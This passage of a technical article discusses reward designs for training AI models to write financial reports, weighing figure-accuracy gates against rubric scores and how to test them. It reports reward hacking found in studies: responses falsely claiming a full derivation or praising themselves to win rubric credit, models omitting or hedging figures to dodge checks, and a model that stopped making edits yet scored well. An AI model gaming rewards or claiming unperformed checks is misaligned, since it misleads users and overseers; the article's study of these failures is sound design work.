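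This is only weak evidence against a threshold on figure accuracy, partly because the second term is length and partly because crossing the threshold in the experiment switches a penalty on. With a threshold of 0.5 and an illustrative penalty of 0.1, an answer with a quality score of 0.49 keeps 0.49, while a slightly better one with 0.51 drops to 0.41. A figure gate also makes the reward jump, but upwards, because a report that reaches the pass mark gains credit.

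If the product is too lenient, a designer can raise figure accuracy to a power instead of adding a threshold. With *c*⁶ × *q*, report B's reward is 0.59, just below A's 0.60, and C's is 0.04. Every correction still increases the reward, but a large enough improvement in the analysis can offset an error.

### Paying for analysis only when the figures pass

Another design gives a separate reward for passing and adds credit for analysis only to samples that pass. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used it to train web-search agents on questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. A judge decides whether the final answer is right. It also determines what share of the linked facts the agent identified, supported with citations and connected to its answer. After rescaling so that the group's highest share is 1, this becomes the rubric score:

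> reward = (1 − α) × *v* + α × *v* × rubric score

Here *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 0.3, the reward is between 0.7 and 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however well supported its reasoning is.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that gave the rubric credit to every sample. The table shows accuracy on four search benchmarks for their 4-billion-parameter model. The last row shows E-GRPO, an earlier method that gives wrong answers credit for the share of correct intermediate entities the agent found.

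| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Final answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Rubric credit for right answers | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Rubric credit for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |

Giving rubric credit to all answers did worse on every benchmark than using no rubric. The researchers explain that some wrong answers got positive advantages when a group had few right answers or many that exceeded the length limit, as often happened early in training. Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, three are wrong but have rubric scores of 0.8 and earn 0.24 each, and four are too long and earn 0. The average is 0.215, so the three wrong answers are above average and training makes them more likely.

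The E-GRPO results suggest that partial credit for failing samples is not always harmful. E-GRPO beat the final-answer reward on three of the four benchmarks with this model, and on two of four with a larger one. It gives partial credit for matching known correct entities, whereas the rubric does not require intermediate entities to match the reference ones.

For financial reports, this distinction suggests giving credit for correct figures to every report and credit for analysis only to reports that pass:

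> reward = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *v* × *q*

Under this rule A earns 0.88, D 0.835, B 0.665 and C 0.42. A failing report always earns less than 0.7 and a passing one at least 0.7, so persuasive analysis cannot make up for a failure. B still outranks C. When every report in a group fails, the model can still learn to get more figures right, but it learns nothing about analysis from that group. D's high score also shows that *c* should be the share of required figures, as in any design meant to prevent omission. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

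Even with a gate, raising the weight on analysis (α) from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks in the paper's experiments. The paper attributes the drop to the model being distracted from finding the right answer.

### Limiting a failure to the analysis that depends on it

If a report has the wrong revenue, its explanation of revenue growth is unreliable, but its discussion of a lawsuit may be perfectly sound. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed a method called GEAR that reduces credit only for the criteria affected by a failure. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric that links criteria to their prerequisites. During training, the method adjusts each criterion's score:

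> adjusted score = judge's score × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × λ) for each prerequisite

Here *s* is the prerequisite's adjusted score, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the link makes a criterion conditional, as when a penalty for missing caveats applies only to answers with medical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

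Suppose B's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, of which it meets eight, and the figure check supplies the prerequisites. Two of the criteria, explaining growth and explaining margins, depend strongly on revenue, and a third, comparing the company with its competitors, depends on it weakly. If revenue is wrong, these three criteria earn 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rubric score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the error is instead in a footnote figure that only one criterion depends on, and only weakly, the score falls to 0.76.

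The unaffected analysis keeps all its credit, so this design preserves more partial credit than a gate on the whole reward. It also permits more compensation, since B could recover the 0.20 lost to wrong revenue by meeting the two remaining criteria, if neither depends on revenue. But B can't earn full credit for persuasive reasoning built on the wrong figure.

The discount weakens along a chain of dependencies. If a valuation depends strongly on the margin analysis, which depends strongly on revenue, a wrong revenue figure leaves the margin analysis with 20% of its credit and the valuation with 36%. If 36% is too high, the graph needs a direct link from revenue to the valuation, which would reduce the valuation's credit to about 7%.

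Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each method. When a criterion failed, their hard gate removed all credit from the criteria that depended on it, but not from the others.

| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on dependent criteria | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

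Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because the judge's verdicts are noisy and one mistaken verdict removes credit from several valid criteria. In human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit justified by a satisfied prerequisite, while the hard gate kept only 23%. A program that compares figures with structured filing data may make fewer mistakes than a judge, so a hard gate on dependent criteria could do better in finance than it did here.

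The benefit depends on having the right links. With randomly rearranged links, Qwen scored 55.8 on the medical test, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 62.9 for GEAR. Human annotators judged 91.7% of a sample of 180 links to be valid, but they did not measure how many links were missing. In a financial report, a program could automatically add the links that follow from arithmetic, such as those between a margin and the profit and revenue used to calculate it.

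It is simpler to write the condition into each criterion, which could then read "explains the change in revenue, using the correct revenue figure". When Lv and colleagues rewrote their rubrics this way and kept the plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. That is more than half of the improvement achieved by GEAR, which scored 73.3.

### Rejecting groups instead of reports

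The check can also decide which groups to train on, without entering any report's reward. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, use a rubric in this way. A separate reward ranks the responses by how likely the model considers a reference answer after reading its own reasoning. A group must then pass two tests, or the algorithm discards it:

- at least one response must satisfy each rubric criterion;
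- every response in the top quarter of the ranking must satisfy at least 60% of the criteria.

Without these tests, a model trained to revise scientific paragraphs sometimes stopped making any changes and still earned high rewards. Adding the tests raised its win rate against the untrained model from 57.8% to 61.6% on that task, and from 54.2% to 56.1% on medical questions. On legal contracts, the score rose only from 80.6 to 80.8. Xu and colleagues did not use the rubric on their financial dataset because its answers were short and could be checked directly.

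The first test would address a weakness of additive rewards for financial reports. If all eight reports in a group misread revenue in the same way, a weighted sum still reinforces the most persuasive one, while the test discards the group. Random errors would almost never trigger the test. If each report independently has a 90% chance of getting revenue right, the chance that all eight get it wrong is one in 100 million.

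The second test is less suitable at its published setting. If B has the wrong revenue but the right net income and earnings per share, it satisfies two of three headline criteria, or 67%. The group passes, and B still earns the highest reward under the graded sum. Requiring 100% would discard the group, so the model still would not learn to prefer A to B.

Within an accepted group, the reward still gives partial credit and lets strong scores offset weak ones as much as before. The first test is therefore most useful with a weighted sum or a product. With a veto or a tiered gate, it would change nothing when every report gets the same headline figure wrong, because all the rewards are already zero.

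## How can a designer test the choice before and during training?

A designer can compare reward rules without training a model. They can take reports the untrained model wrote, change one thing at a time, and record how much each candidate reward changes.

### Editing reports one change at a time

The table applies this test to report A from the four-report example. Report A has 20 correct figures and a rubric score of 0.60. The weight on figures and the cap are both 0.3, and the tiered gate has three headline figures. The judge is assumed to miss the changed figures but to mark one more of 20 equally weighted criteria as met when an unsupported paragraph is added, which raises the rubric score by 0.05.

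| Edit to report A | Graded sum | Veto | Cap at 0.3 | Product | Tiered gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change revenue | −0.015 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.030 | −0.72 |
| Change a footnote figure | −0.015 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.030 | −0.018 |
| Delete a correct footnote figure, or hedge it so that the check skips it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add an unsupported paragraph | +0.035 | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.035 |
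| Change revenue and add the paragraph | +0.020 | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.018 | −0.72 |

In the last row, the edited report has the wrong revenue and an unsupported paragraph, yet it earns more than the original under both the graded sum and the product. A designer should reject any rule with that result, or change its settings and repeat the test. The graded sum passes once the weight on figures exceeds 0.5. The product passes if it uses the sixth power of figure accuracy, which gives the edited report 0.48.

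The veto passes that test but does badly on two others. It lowers the reward as much for a wrong footnote figure as for a wrong revenue figure, which rules it out if the designer considers the footnote minor. It also gives the model a stronger incentive to delete figures it might get wrong. If the model gets the footnote figure right nine times in ten, deleting it raises the expected reward by 0.06 under the veto but by only 0.0015 under the graded sum. If the model can delete or hedge a correct figure without losing reward, the check needs a list of required figures and no exemption for hedged ones.

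A change in reward matters only relative to the other reward differences in the group, so the designer should put each edited report back into its group and recompute the advantages. In the four-report group, one wrong figure lowers report A's advantage from −0.12 to −0.26 under the graded sum, and from +1.26 to −0.58 under the veto.

A program can swap the figures, but writing hedges and new paragraphs takes a language model. Yu and colleagues used one to build test data for their reward on image questions. They prompted the model to produce a rewrite that has one specified fault but still looks natural, then to list the value the rewrite gives for each criterion and the credit it deserves.

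The test also needs a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, as a control. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited medical answers in this way, a paraphrase alone raised the reward by about 1 point out of 100. If a paraphrase raised A's rubric score by 0.01, the graded sum would rise by 0.007, almost half the penalty for a wrong figure. The designer should therefore repeat each edit on many reports and test whether the average change differs from the control. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applies significance tests to reward models, which are trained to score responses. On chat prompts, one model gave significant results for all ten types of change and another for six.

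The unsupported paragraph should sometimes claim that the report has already passed its checks, with a sentence such as "all figures match the company's annual report". In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions with a rubric reward. In one version, 75.2% of the responses contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer. One response falsely claimed to include a full derivation and earned full marks, while another model's response with actual formulas earned 0.648. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it to give no credit for such claims, the version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

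### Measuring the untrained model and the check

The edits show what a rule would reward, but the model can learn from a gate only if some of its reports pass. Whether any pass depends on how many figures a report states, how often each is correct, and how often the check rejects correct figures.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from JPMorganChase, measured the first two for four commercial research agents writing about listed companies. In one of two report formats, the agents averaged 16 to 22 numeric claims per report, and the cited sources supported 50% to 85% of them. The best agent averaged 18.7 numeric claims per report, of which 84.9% were supported. If errors were independent, about 5% of its reports would pass a strict veto, and all the reports would fail in 68% of groups of eight. Accuracy against filings would be higher, because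 a correct number with a dead link counts as unsupported. The agents date from 2025, so a designer should expect better results from current models.

Counting passing reports directly is safer than calculating the pass rate from the accuracy of each figure, because errors cluster. The designer can sample eight reports for each of a hundred filings and score them all under every candidate rule. A gate is workable if at least two of the eight reports pass for most filings. Otherwise, the gate needs fewer figures, or training needs partial credit or easier prompts at the start. The accuracy of each type of figure shows how far to shorten the gate's list. If revenue, net income and earnings per share are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, about 86% of reports pass a gate on those three.

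Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a person to check reports by hand. Haque and colleagues had a language model verify claims in professional analysts' reports from one firm, and it marked 4.7% as errors. They looked into some of these and found that the cause was generally rounding or conflicting evidence. One analyst had given the price of an acquisition as $6 billion instead of the $6.5 billion in the press release, and the verifier allowed a difference of only 1%.

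A small hand-checked sample can miss a false-alarm rate that is high enough to matter. Even if the check raises no false alarms on 300 correct figures, its true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a veto would reject 18% of fully correct 20-figure reports. If the rate is too high for a veto on every figure, the designer can apply the veto only to figures that the check reads reliably and give partial credit for the rest.

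### What to watch during training

The same quantities can change once training starts. The warning signs depend on the rule.

| Signal | Warning sign with a gate | Warning sign with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with equal rewards | Stays high because every report fails | Looks low, although figure accuracy hardly varies within groups |
| Figures per report | Falls | Rises, and so does the number of errors |
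| Figure accuracy | Rises only for gated figures | Stalls or falls while the rubric score rises |
| Rubric score | Stalls because too few reports pass | Rises, but independent graders see no improvement |
| Accuracy on figures the reward never checks | Falls behind accuracy on checked figures | Falls behind accuracy on checked figures |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a library for training language models, logs the share of samples in groups whose rewards are all equal, the average output length and the average of each reward function. A veto written as one function would appear in that log as a single number, so the designer has to record figure accuracy and the rubric score separately.

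verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide written for image-generating models, treats a share of equal-reward groups that stays above 0.5 as a warning. It adds that the average spread of rewards usually declines before that share jumps. The threshold is only a rough guide. In a standard mathematics run with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found equal rewards in 53.6% of steps early in training and 61.8% late in training.

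With a weighted sum, rubric scores alone can raise the share of groups whose rewards differ. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, added rubric scores to a reward for the final answer, and this created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups whose rewards had been equal. In a financial report, such differences would train only the analysis, so a designer using a sum should also log the share of groups in which every report has the same figure accuracy.

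The designer can measure accuracy on unchecked figures by leaving a whole category, such as segment results, out of the reward and checking it only to log the accuracy. Leaving out figures at random would reveal less, because the model couldn't learn which ones to neglect. Forecasts are another useful category. Haque and colleagues found an AI-written report that assumed revenue would grow 8% a year, while its own table implied 9.9%. A program can find that contradiction without a filing.

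The total reward can rise while the figures become less accurate. Suppose training with the graded sum raises the average rubric score from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers figure accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70. The total rises from 0.705 to 0.735, although a 20-figure report would average six errors instead of one. Under a veto, the total can rise because reports get thinner. If each figure is right 90% of the time, a shift from full reports like A to thin ones like D raises the average reward from 0.07 to 0.27 with no gain in accuracy.

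Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training failures, describes a real case in which the reward for a small search agent was a weighted sum of correctness and several measures of behaviour, such as whether answers used the retrieved text. By about step 1,000, the training score had reached roughly 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short, but doubling the limit did not prevent another collapse.

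Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and rises smoothly to 0.73 for a right one. After this change, the agent no longer gained reward by getting worse. A run without this gate did not collapse, but it performed worse. This evidence comes from one practitioner's runs, and Verma warns that such a gate cannot help when almost every answer is wrong.

A designer may need to split the rubric score by type of criterion. Ryu and colleagues found that, with a standard coverage reward in medicine, models met 15.0 percentage points more of the criteria that require content but 3.2 points fewer of those that require avoiding something. For financial reports, separate curves for "discusses liquidity risk" and "makes no unsupported claims" would reveal the same pattern if it occurred.

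### Scores that the reward cannot influence

To check whether a higher rubric score means better analysis, the designer needs a second assessment that never enters the reward. Plotting the parts of the reward separately does not show this, because training optimizes the rubric score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in the stronger judge could not explain these declines, because it would shift the whole curve equally. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which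 is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training response.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. They calculate it from the probabilities that the trained model assigns to text, and it detected when a model trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

A second judge may share the first one's taste for polished writing, so a measure based on outcomes is more independent. In the Intuit study of financial advice, Ben Shoham and colleagues built one from businesses' past records:

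1. A separate language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions, or excluded it if none fitted.
2. For each action, the researchers compared the later gross-profit growth of businesses that had taken it with that of businesses that had taken other actions. One statistical model adjusted for how likely a business was to take the action, and another predicted its growth with and without it. The method is unbiased if either model is right.
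3. Each recommendation received the average estimated effect of its action among businesses that were about equally likely to take it.

The researchers applied both assessments to six models, each tested on 500 businesses in each of five runs.

| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated effect on gross-profit growth | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
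| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

Training improved the model on every measure, so its higher score from the judge probably did not come only from adapting to the judge. But among the five models that had not trained against this judge, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the estimated effects is −0.3. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the judge's score was a poor guide to which model's advice matched profitable actions.

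Besides relying on observational data, the audit ignores the numbers in the text, so it could not replace a figure check.

For company reports, the company's later results can serve as the outcome. Haque and colleagues collected 100 professional reports on 25 large US companies, from two research firms and two fiscal quarters, and had the four agents write reports on the same companies. GPT-5 rated the writing and analysis from 1 to 4. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts in 80% of comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4's did in 31%. The researchers separately measured how far forecasts were from actual results and how many numeric claims the cited sources supported. The table gives the results for the first firm and for agents using its format.

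| Writer | Writing and analysis | Average forecast error | Numeric claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 50.2% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 73.7% |
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | 17.1% | not measured in the same way |

A different agent leads in each column. Gemini's reports had the best writing and analysis, OpenAI's had the best-supported numbers, and Grok's had the most accurate forecasts but the least-supported numbers. If the writing score is rescaled from 0 to 1 and used as the rubric score, Gemini ranks above OpenAI under both the graded sum (0.51 to 0.49) and the product (0.30 to 0.29), although its share of unsupported numbers was twice OpenAI's.

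The forecast errors should be read with some caution because the agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. The only safeguard against using later information was an instruction not to use it. A designer who wants to use forecasts as an independent measure should have the model write before the results are known.

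Finally, the designer can train the same starting model for a short time with each remaining rule. Each rule needs more than one run, because Verma warns that a gain of 2 percentage points can be smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A veto and a weighted sum give the same report different scores, so the designer can't compare runs by their rewards. Every run needs to be evaluated with the same unchecked figures and the same independent graders.
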